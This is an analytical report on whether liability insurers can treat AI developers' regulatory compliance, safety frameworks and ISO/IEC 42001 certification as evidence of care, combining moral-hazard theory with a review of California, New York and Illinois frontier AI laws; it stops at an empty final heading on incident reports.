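# Regulatory compliance and standards certification as evidence of AI developers' care for liability insurers

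## What insurers need to know about a developer's care

Liability insurance pays the damages and legal costs that a business owes to people it has harmed. The insurer sets the price before any harm occurs, so it has to judge how careful the business is. AI developers publish or obtain a growing number of documents about how careful they are, because laws require them or standards bodies and customers ask for them. An insurer could treat these documents as evidence of care, meaning the precautions a developer takes to prevent its AI from causing harm. However, the evidence may not be good enough to set a premium or to justify refusing a claim.

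Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, applies for $100 million of liability cover. With its application it sends its safety framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The underwriter, who decides for the insurer whether to offer cover and at what price, can learn from these documents that the developer wrote down a procedure and that an outside auditor found its management processes in order. The underwriter would still not know whether the safety team had time to finish its tests before the last release, whether a manager overrode the results, or whether the tests could have caught the kind of failure that leads to a lawsuit.

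In a box in the report on generative AI by the Geneva Association (2025), an international insurance research body, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine writes that an insurer must verify whether a company keeps its precautions working over time. Asaka adds that indicators of good AI governance, such as ISO 42001, are still evolving and remain hard to evaluate robustly.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

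Not knowing how careful a developer is exposes an insurer to moral hazard, among other problems. Moral hazard means that people have less reason to take care once someone else pays for their losses. Suppose extra testing costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million court judgment from 5% to 2%. The testing saves $3 million a year on average, so an uninsured developer gains by doing it. If the developer is fully insured at a fixed premium, it still pays the $2 million, but the $3 million saving goes to the insurer, so the developer has a financial reason to stop testing. An insurer that could confirm the testing could reward it with a premium cut of between $2 million and $3 million, which would leave both sides better off.

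Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want cover most when the insurer cannot tell buyers apart. Suppose one developer tests its systems and has an expected loss of $2 million a year, while another skips the tests and has an expected loss of $5 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge each $3.5 million. The careful developer may find that too expensive and leave, in which case the insurer collects $3.5 million to cover an expected loss of $5 million.

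The Geneva Association found possible signs of adverse selection in a survey of businesses that use AI, though not of those that build it. It surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, and demand for cover was strongest among firms that used generative AI most often or had suffered severe failures with it. This is weak evidence, because an insurer can ask about heavy use or past failures and set the premium accordingly. Insurers would have more trouble with differences in care that they cannot detect by asking.

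The example of moral hazard also assumes that the developer is careful before it buys insurance, which may not be true. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that frontier developers already have too little reason to take care. They are racing for a very large market, competitors share the benefits of any safety research they pay for, and a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt them before they had paid their victims. On this view, an insurer with its own money at stake could make developers take more care than they would without insurance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, is arguing against the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce risk. To reward precautions, an insurer must be able to tell which developers are taking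 them.

### What makes evidence usable

A fact about care is observable if the insurer can see it, and verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or arbitrator. Much of what two firms know about each other is observable but not verifiable. For example, an underwriter who spends a week at the developer's offices may become convinced that the safety staff are afraid to delay a launch. The underwriter can act on this by declining the business, but the insurer could hardly prove it to a judge two years later.

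Contractible evidence must also be defined clearly enough that a price, a condition or a right to refuse payment can depend on it. A clause that requires the developer to "test its models adequately" is too vague. Even if perfect records show what the developer did, the two sides will disagree after a loss about whether it was adequate. A clause that names the tests, the models and the deadline is more likely to be clear enough.

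Evidence can be easy to observe, prove and write into a contract without being informative about future losses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easy to use in these ways because it either was or was not valid on a given date, but certified developers might still cause as much harm as uncertified ones. The text of a safety framework is public, and anyone can prove what it contains, but insurers need to know whether the developer followed it, and most of that information is inside the company.

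Information can also help an insurer predict losses without showing how careful a developer is. Trout points out that cyber insurers have controlled their overall losses using rough indicators such as a company's size and sector. An AI insurer could similarly use the scale on which a developer deploys its models. Premiums would then rise with activity, which discourages some risk-taking, but a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one operating at the same scale. An insurer's success in pricing its whole portfolio is therefore poor evidence that it can tell how careful each developer is.

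A liability insurer pays for legal liability, which can fall even when harm does not. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder after an incident, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's expected payments, but the policyholder lost the chance to learn what had gone wrong.

### Five ways to write evidence into a policy

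Suppose that before each release, a developer runs the tests that its safety framework prescribes. An insurer can use this information in five ways, which differ in when someone checks it and who pays if it is false.

The insurer may make testing for dangerous capabilities a condition of eligibility and refuse to quote until it has seen the test records. It checks them only once, before the policy starts. If the records don't reflect meaningful testing and the contract gives the insurer no other protection, it must still pay claims because the policy is in force. Trout wants AI insurers to require adherence to a robust safety standard in this way, and cites cyber insurers, who have come to agree on requiring a few security controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. That control is far easier to define than a programme of tests for dangerous capabilities.

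With a premium credit, the developer can still buy cover without running the tests, but it pays less if it runs them. The insurer checks for them when it quotes and again at renewal. If the information is false, the insurer collects too little premium for the risk, which in the example above means $2 million against an expected loss of $5 million. If the insurer later raises its prices to recover the difference, honest policyholders share the cost.

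Under a continuing duty, the developer promises to run the tests throughout the policy period. Lawyers call this promise a warranty or a condition, depending on its wording and the consequences of a breach. The insurer can in principle check compliance at any time, but unless it pays for monitoring, it will often check only after a claim. A developer that breaks the promise can lose cover, to an extent that depends on the law. In the United Kingdom, under the Insurance Act 2015, a breach of warranty generally suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it. Many American states let the insurer refuse cover only if the breach had some bearing on the risk or the loss.

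The developer may also declare in its insurance application that it has run the prescribed tests before every release to date. The insurer relies on this declaration when it decides whether to offer cover and at what price. It usually checks the declaration only lightly at that stage and examines it closely after a large claim, when it has a reason to pay for an investigation. If the declaration was false and the truth would have changed the insurer's decision or price, the insurer may be able to void the policy, although some jurisdictions also require an intent to deceive. If the insurer voids the policy, the developer bears the loss itself.

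Finally, an exclusion removes a class of losses from the policy, such as harm from a model that the developer released without the prescribed tests. Nobody needs to check whether the exclusion applies until a claim arrives. Courts generally expect the insurer to prove that it does, so missing or ambiguous test records hurt the insurer. If the insurer proves it, the developer pays for that loss but keeps its cover for others.

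A clause that lets the insurer refuse payment over a false statement or broken promise seems safest for the insurer, because the developer then has to cover the loss. But if the developer cannot pay, the loss falls on the people the AI harmed, who had no part in the contract. Early checks avoid this, but someone competent has to do them.

Sources disagree about how far insurers can keep checking policyholders after they sign, even in cyber insurance, the usual model for AI. Trout reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan their policyholders' systems continuously, partly through arrangements with cloud providers, instead of relying on a long annual questionnaire. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the cyber market needed about 20 years to mature and never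 developed the verification methods that would have let underwriters control risk as well as price it. The two accounts may differ mainly over timing, as Trout calls the scanning recent. An outside scan can detect an unpatched server but not whether a developer's managers ignored a test result. An insurer could, however, commission adversarial tests of the model itself, which Trout considers cheap compared with the effort of learning about nuclear risk in the early days of that industry.

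### Frontier developers and deployers

Frontier developers buy little cover relative to what they might owe. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a *Financial Times* story reported by Reuters (Insurance Journal, 8 October 2025). One person said the figure was significantly lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from multibillion-dollar claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry broadly lacked the capacity to insure model providers. Underwriters face a different problem with a deployer, a business that uses an AI system built on a developer's model.

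Anthropic is in a similar position. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, Anthropic also warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

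A developer in this position bears most of a very large loss itself, up to the point of bankruptcy, so insurance only slightly weakens its incentive to avoid one. Moral hazard is a greater concern for the smaller losses that the policy covers. A developer can also insure itself instead of buying from outside insurers. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money and forming a captive, an insurance company owned by its own policyholder. A captive doesn't need to rely on certificates, since its parent has the facts. But Trout observes that such captives lack the independence to act as a real check on the parent.

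Most AI insurance now on sale is for deployers and for smaller firms that sell AI products. CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per insured. Underwriters ask how a hospital or bank supervises its AI system, but the customer knows little about how the developer trained and tested the model. One fault in that model could cause losses at thousands of policyholders at once, so insurers of deployers have a strong interest in documents about the developer's care from sources other than their own customers.

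Many ordinary business policies cover AI losses only because nobody thought to exclude them, but this is changing. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that standard wording to remove generative AI from general liability cover has been available since January 2026. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, an American drafter of policy forms unrelated to the standards body ISO. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions during 2026, and cites a 23 April report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Some insurers may not use the exclusions once approved. A blanket exclusion applies however careful the business is, so evidence of care makes no difference.

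### The Geneva Association's assessment

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association's report of October 2025, is the fullest published assessment of whether insurers can cover generative AI. It applies nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be, how large the average loss is, how often losses happen, and how much more the policyholder knows than the insurer. Two concern the market (adequate premiums and acceptable limits) and two concern society (consistency with public policy and legal permissibility). The report grades each criterion green, yellow or red, where red means that the risk violates insurability under traditional models. Its summary singles out the worst possible loss, the average loss and the gap in knowledge between policyholder and insurer.

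CSIS relies on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. According to its executive summary, generative AI fails three criteria and five more are under strain, but a few pages later three fail and the other six are at risk. CSIS also lists loss frequency among the failures, while the Geneva summary lists average loss instead. The original assessment of frequency is fairly mild, since data are scarce now but Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to assess in the medium term. The summary they reissued in June 2026 names the same three criteria as before, so a later revision does not explain the difference.

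Both papers put asymmetric information among the worst problems, and CSIS calls it the most fundamental. The Geneva report describes its grades as subjective and open to debate, and they concern generative AI across all kinds of business. The report says little about developers in particular. It notes that insurers have trouble verifying developers' safety measures, especially for open-source models that other people can modify. It suggests that insurers write audits, third-party certifications and reporting duties into their policies, and says this should make pricing more accurate. It offers no loss data to show that developers with such certificates cause less harm.

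## What economic theory says about compliance as a signal

Economists have studied moral hazard in insurance since the 1960s, mostly with drivers, householders and employees in mind. Their models give a condition that evidence must meet to be worth including in a policy, and a way to work out how strongly including it would encourage care. Whether developers with a given certificate have fewer accidents is an empirical question that the models cannot answer.

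### Care that the insurer can and cannot see

According to Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), an insurer that observes care can cover the whole loss and still reward precautions through the premium. An insurer that cannot observe care has to leave part of the loss with the policyholder to preserve the incentive to take precautions. This is why Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) expect competitive markets with moral hazard to offer incomplete cover.

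How much of a loss a developer must bear for care to be worth its cost depends on that cost and on how much care reduces the probability of the loss. Suppose a developer could cause a loss of $100 million, with a yearly probability of 2% if it takes care and 6% if it doesn't, and that care costs $2 million a year. Care lowers the developer's expected yearly payment by 4% of the amount it bears, so it would have to bear at least $50 million for the saving to cover the $2 million.

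Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that the best accident policy includes a deductible (a part of the loss that the policyholder pays) if care makes losses of every size less likely. But Danzon, in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, argues that an automatic deductible is unlikely to be optimal for liability cover where victims must show negligence, courts make mistakes and defending a case is expensive.

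Little of this theory deals with AI. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models a company that sells software for diagnosing Covid-19. The company's effort is the amount of training data it collects, and the insurer sees only the resulting losses. The contract sets a premium and the share of the loss that the insurer covers, and involves no audit or certificate. Ge and Zhu suggest that the insurance could itself work as a certificate, since a buyer might take an insured system to be a good one, but this assumes that the insurer can judge quality.

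### The informativeness condition

Certificates belong to a middle case, in which the insurer sees something related to care but not care itself. Holmström's main result covers this case. Write *a* for the developer's care, *x* for the loss and *y* for an additional signal, such as an audit result. Let *f(x, y; a)* be the probability of seeing that loss together with that signal, given the level of care. The signal is uninformative if this probability splits into two factors:

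*f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)*

A signal is informative if it reveals something about a developer's care that the developer's losses do not. Holmström proved that adding a signal to the contract can make both parties better off if and only if the signal is informative in this sense. With only two levels of care, a signal is informative if careful and careless developers with the same losses are not equally likely to produce it. An auditor who reported only whether the developer had any claims paid last year would add nothing for an insurer that had paid those claims.

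Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb write in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* that economists regard the informativeness principle as the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use, and Holmström writes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. A pass-or-fail result can also improve the contract, although it discards detail.

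A signal can provide evidence about the cause of a loss as well as the developer's conduct. Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If an inspection can show which part failed, the best contract pays him more when that part was outside his control. An insurer could similarly give an AI developer better terms if the developer's logs showed that a customer had removed the safeguards before the accident.

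The theorem does not establish how much a signal is worth, and an audit that costs $500,000 a year may be worth less than that. It also assumes that the agent, here the developer, dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can bear the consequences of its own choices. A developer that could pay for any loss it might cause could come close to this case, but the argument fails for losses large enough to bankrupt the developer.

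### A lax test and a strict test

A worked example shows how much the quality of a test matters. In this example, half of developers are careful, with an expected loss of $2 million a year, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $6 million a year. Without a test, the insurer breaks even by charging every developer $4 million a year.

A lax test passes 95% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones. Out of 1,000 developers, half of them careful, 475 careful and 350 careless ones pass. If expected losses are $2 million for a careful developer and $6 million for a careless one, the 825 that pass average $3.70 million each. The 175 that fail, 25 careful and 150 careless, average $5.43 million.

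A strict test also passes 95% of careful developers, but only 10% of careless ones. 475 careful and 50 careless developers pass, and their average expected loss is $2.38 million. The average is $5.79 million for the 25 careful and 450 careless developers that fail.

The amount a developer saves on average by taking care is the increase in its chance of passing multiplied by the difference between the two premiums. This is 25% × $1.73 million, or $0.43 million, under the lax test and 85% × $3.41 million, or $2.90 million, under the strict test.

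| | Premium after a pass | Premium after a fail | Expected premium saved by taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $4.00m | $4.00m | $0 |
| Lax test | $3.70m | $5.43m | $0.43m |
| Strict test | $2.38m | $5.79m | $2.90m |

Care reduces the expected loss by $4 million, so a fully insured developer keeps about a tenth of the benefit under the lax test and almost three-quarters under the strict one. If care costs $2 million, it is worthwhile for the developer only under the strict test. If care costs $3.5 million, it is not worthwhile for the developer under either test, although it would still prevent more loss than it costs.

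The lax test has some value, as Holmström's theorem implies. Without a test, the developer must bear $50 million of the loss for care to pay for itself. With the lax test, it must bear about $44 million, because the premium difference supplies part of the incentive. With the strict test, the insurer can cover the whole loss and care still pays for itself.

Tests are especially useful when losses are rare, because an insurer then learns little from a clean record. A careful developer has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a loss, and a careless one has a 94% chance. An insurer would need about seven clean years to learn as much as it would from one pass on the lax test, and about 54 to learn as much as it would from one pass on the strict test.

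These figures apply when half of developers are careful. If more developers take care because of the premiums, the fair premiums change too. Under the strict test, taking care lowers a developer's expected premium by $2.23 million once 90% of developers are careful, but by only $0.52 million once 99% are. At 99%, most developers that fail the test are careful but unlucky, and a competing insurer would cover them at a lower price. Holmström's contract avoids this problem because it fixes the penalty before the developer chooses how much care to take, and the penalty applies even though both sides can work out that the developer probably took care. Insurers that set a new price each year may find it hard to keep such a commitment.

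An insurer can also save money by running the test only after a loss, which Holmström calls a conditional information system. Suppose everyone pays the same premium, and the insurer refuses a claim if the developer then fails the strict test. A careful developer expects to lose 2% × 5% × $100 million, or $0.1 million a year, through refused claims. A careless one expects to lose 6% × 90% × $100 million, or $5.4 million. Care is therefore worth $5.3 million a year to the developer, more than under the annual test, and the insurer rarely has to pay for testing. This works only if the developer can pay the $100 million itself and the evidence survives until the claim. *Nitpicky Insurers and the Law of Contracts*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, likewise finds that the contract should take the circumstances of a loss into account if the insurer can observe them at no cost. It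 notes that in practice insurers observe them only in some cases.

### Certificates that every developer must hold

Now suppose that a certificate is voluntary, and that 80% of careful developers hold it but only 20% of careless ones do. Fair premiums are $2.8 million for holders and $5.2 million for everyone else. A new law then requires the certificate, and every developer obtains it. Careful and careless developers are now equally likely to hold it, so it no longer meets the informativeness condition. If the law changes nothing else, the insurer again charges everyone $4 million.

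The law may still reduce accidents. Suppose careless developers must take precautions to get the certificate, and these cut their yearly chance of a loss from 6% to 4%. The average expected loss falls from $4 million to $3 million, and the insurer can lower all its premiums. It still cannot tell the developers with a 2% risk from those with a 4% risk, so it has no basis for rewarding those that do more than the law requires. An insurer can thus have good reason to cut premiums across the market when a safety law is adopted, but not to give one developer a discount for proving that it complies.

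Even when every developer has the certificate, an insurer that obtains their audit reports could compare how many serious faults each report lists and how long each developer took to fix its faults. Getting caught breaking the law is also an informative signal of a developer's care, though it probably comes late.

### When premiums depend on the test

In Holmström's model, the developer chooses only how much care to take. Real developers can also improve the signal by spending money on passing the test instead of on safety.

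Suppose consultants offer to raise a careless developer's chance of passing the strict test from 10% to 60% for $300,000, by rehearsing staff for interviews and tidying the paperwork. At the premiums in the table, the extra chance of passing is worth 50% × $3.41 million, or $1.70 million, so the developer gains $1.40 million after paying the consultants. Taking care would save $2.90 million in premium and cost $2 million, for a gain of $0.90 million. A fully insured developer would therefore hire the consultants rather than take care.

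Once every careless developer has done this, the insurer sees more losses than before among developers that pass. The fair premium after a pass rises to $3.55 million, and care saves only $0.70 million in expected premium, so the strict test works little better than the lax one. A pass rate measured before insurers offered discounts would have poorly predicted what happened afterwards.

Rewarding one kind of safety work can also draw effort away from others. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel lecture, describes Holmström's move from models focused narrowly on performance pay to models of employees with several tasks. In the later models, paying for the tasks that an employer can measure may lead employees to neglect the rest. A premium discount for documented tests of dangerous capabilities could likewise lead a safety team to neglect investigating unexplained behaviour,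 if the results of those investigations are hard to count.

Coaching for a test is less of a problem when taking care is the easiest way to pass. An unannounced test of the model is harder to prepare for than a review of written procedures. Who runs the test also matters, because auditors may be reluctant to fail a developer that chose and paid them.

### Lower harm and lower liability

In the theory discussed so far, careful developers cause fewer losses. Compliance can also save a liability insurer money without making anyone safer. The insurer's expected payout is the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that a court holds the developer liable, multiplied by the damages. Compliance that lowers either of the last two reduces the payout, even if the chance of harm stays the same.

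*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) separates the chance of an accident from the chance of being found liable, for a firm that is liable only if a court finds its precautions inadequate. The firm's expected cost is *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*, where *x* is its level of precaution, *C* is the cost of that precaution, *A* is the expected cost of accidents and *R* is the probability that the court finds the precaution inadequate. More precaution lowers both *A* (the "injury effect") and *R* (the "liability effect"). Both effects reduce the firm's expected liability, but only the injury effect reduces the harm from accidents.

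For example, if a developer has a 4% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm, and courts would hold it liable half the time, its insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. If a certificate reflects better testing that halves the chance of harm, the insurer's expected payment falls to $1 million, and so does the expected uncompensated harm to victims. If the certificate only helps persuade judges, and halves the chance of liability, the insurer's expected payment also falls to $1 million. But expected harm stays at $4 million, and the part that victims bear rises from $2 million to $3 million.

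An insurer would offer certified developers the same discount whether certification reduced harm or only reduced successful claims. Neither the discount nor a record of low claim payments is therefore evidence on its own that certified developers are safer. Telling the two effects apart would require records of all harmful incidents, including those that never led to a successful claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. It reports that sceptics point to real cases of insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability through box-checking exercises.

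### Regulation combined with liability

A regulator can require care directly instead of relying on the threat of damages. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, asks when a society should use regulation, liability, or both. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across firms. The regulator must therefore set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for firms that could do little harm and too weak for those that could do a lot. Under liability, more dangerous firms choose to take more care, but a firm still takes too little if its victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets.

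Using both safety regulation and liability is often best. A firm subject to both takes the level of care the standard requires or the level the threat of liability would induce, whichever is higher. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, since liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it.

The working-paper version, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a numerical example in which firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms are also liable, have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm would spend less than that without it. If firms instead have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance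 of being sued, liability is too weak to help, and the best standard is again $86.12.

Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, firms can always pay damages but do not know how much care a court will later require. Firms take too little care when this uncertainty is large, because a little extra care does not much improve their chances in court, and too much when it is small, because a little extra care can decide the case. A minimum safety standard raises care in both situations, so it helps when firms take too little and makes matters worse when they take too much. In the published version, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) recommend that, where a standard helps, it be set below the level that would be ideal if it were used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, found the argument incomplete and completed it with a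 mild extra assumption.

The 1987 paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. Frontier AI is probably another, because courts have had little chance to decide what counts as adequate testing of a model. If so, the theory implies that a minimum standard would be useful even for developers rich enough to pay for the harm they cause.

Later papers add other reasons for combining the two. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find that negligence liability alone is inefficient for harms such as death, for which damages never fully compensate the victim. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, focus on the risk that mistaken court judgments discourage useful activity. They argue that complying with a safety standard should sometimes remove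 liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Shavell, by contrast, describes a legal system in which compliance gives no immunity. If compliance did remove liability, a compliant developer would cost almost nothing to insure, however much harm it did.

In both main models, the regulator can observe care. Shavell's regulator does not know how much harm a firm could do, but it can check that the firm meets the standard before allowing it to operate. Kolstad and colleagues assume that everyone knows the standard and that the regulator enforces it with certainty. Proof of compliance is therefore proof that the firm took at least the care the standard requires. An agency that receives a developer's safety framework but cannot check whether staff follow it knows much less about the developer's care than the regulator in either model would.

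Neither model includes an insurer. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) examines how insurance changes the incentives that liability creates, both with and without insurers having information about policyholders' behaviour. Without that information, fixed-premium policies covering all damages would remove the extra incentive that the joint system relies on. In the example with the $70 standard, every firm would then spend exactly $70, although the best standard without an effective threat of liability is $86.12. Because every firm would comply, an insurer could not use compliance to restore the lost incentive and would need evidence of care beyond the legal minimum.

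## US frontier AI laws: what they disclose and what weight they carry in court

The American states that regulate frontier AI (California, New York and Illinois) require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and to report serious incidents to a state agency. None of the three gives an agency the job of testing models, whereas the regulator in Shavell's model can check that a firm takes the care the law requires.

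### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then replaced its text in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026.

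The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

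| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Sent only to government | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Same | Same |
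| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

All three laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The law does not provide for sharing the reports with insurers, but the office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

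Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, but New York does not, although CSIS writes that both do. A developer in New York must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and each transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by reporting that. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as the way Illinois went further than the other two states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) indicates that advocates had sought such a requirement in both earlier laws without success, which may explain CSIS's error.

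Illinois sets some standards for auditors' independence, although CSIS also writes that neither state does. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Illinois does not license the auditors, as CSIS says, and its law gives a clean audit no special weight in court.

### The documents as contract evidence

An insurer that wants to rely on one of these documents needs to know who can read it, how specific it is, when the developer made it, whether an outsider checked it, and what happens if it is false.

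| Document | Public? | Specific? | Dated? | Checked by an outsider? | Penalty for a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, with redactions | As specific as the developer makes it | Yes, but changes can appear 30 days late | In Illinois | Yes |
| Transparency report | Yes, with redactions | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Yes, at each release | In Illinois | Yes |
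| Summary of internal-use risks | No | Summary only | Yes, usually every three months | In Illinois | Yes |
| Incident report | No | Short description | Yes | A state agency reviews it | Probably |
| Illinois audit report | Redacted copy | Lists material departures from the rules | Yes, yearly | It is the outside check | None stated for the auditor |

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. This ban on false statements is not limited to published documents, so its wording could cover an answer in an insurance application. It does not apply to statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

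Enforcement is weaker because only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, and an insurer that relied on a false statement cannot sue under these laws. The first $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Part of the ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

An insurer would therefore do better to copy the statement into its own contract. If a developer with $300 million of cover declares in its application that it followed its framework, and the declaration is false, it could lose that cover. The public document helps because it establishes what the developer promised, and the attorney general's power gives the developer a second, smaller reason to tell the truth.

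A developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but nothing in the three laws stops it from showing the full text to an insurer under a confidentiality agreement. The developer must describe and justify the redaction where it can and keep the full text for five years. Lawsuits can arrive more than five years after a model's release, so an insurer might require the developer to keep its records for longer.

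Mandatory documents may also help insurers vet clients without losing their business. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires because brokers and clients resist more intrusive checks, and a demanding insurer can lose business to its competitors. Providing an audit report that the law already requires is almost no extra work or expense for the client, so an insurer that asks for one is less likely to drive the client away than one that wants to send in its own engineers.

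A more serious limitation is that the frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, while many of the claims against developers are of other kinds. CSIS mentions copyright suits against OpenAI and a suit by parents over the suicide of their 16-year-old, who had talked with ChatGPT at length. A developer could comply fully with all three laws without addressing either kind of claim. The property-damage threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, more than three times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's insurance cover. The documents therefore describe precautions against losses that would exhaust such a policy, but contain much less about losses within its limits.

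### Publishing a framework and following it

All three laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and is much harder to prove than failing to publish it.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before it releases any new model, outside experts will finish testing the model's ability to help make biological weapons. To prove that the developer kept this promise, an insurer would need the experts' dated report, a record of which version of the model they tested, and the release log. In California and New York, the insurer has to ask the developer for these records.

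From 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers to undergo an annual audit. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. That assessment covers whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which is directly relevant to an underwriter worried about managers who override test results. A lead auditor signs the report, and the developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

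An insurer could make a clean audit report a condition of cover, reduce the premium for one, or require the developer to correct each listed fault within 90 days. But it would have trouble checking the auditor's work. The developer may forbid the auditor from copying or removing documents, or even taking notes, so after a loss there may be little to examine apart from the report and the developer's own files. The audit also does not cover the law's section on incident reports, so an auditor need not ask whether the developer reported every incident.

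*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that pays a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to promise little. A commitment to "test models as appropriate", for example, is almost impossible to breach. A developer that makes no precise commitments would have a cleaner audit than one that makes 20 and breaks two, but could easily be the worse risk.

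New York's wording may discourage this a little. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, governance and the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. None of the three laws sets a minimum number of tests or a maximum level of risk.

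The developer can also change its commitments, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. The version on its website may therefore be out of date when an underwriter reads it. An insurer can attach a particular version to the policy and require notice before any change. The developer would then owe the insurer the original commitments even if it weakened the public ones during the policy period.

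### Incident reports and loss data

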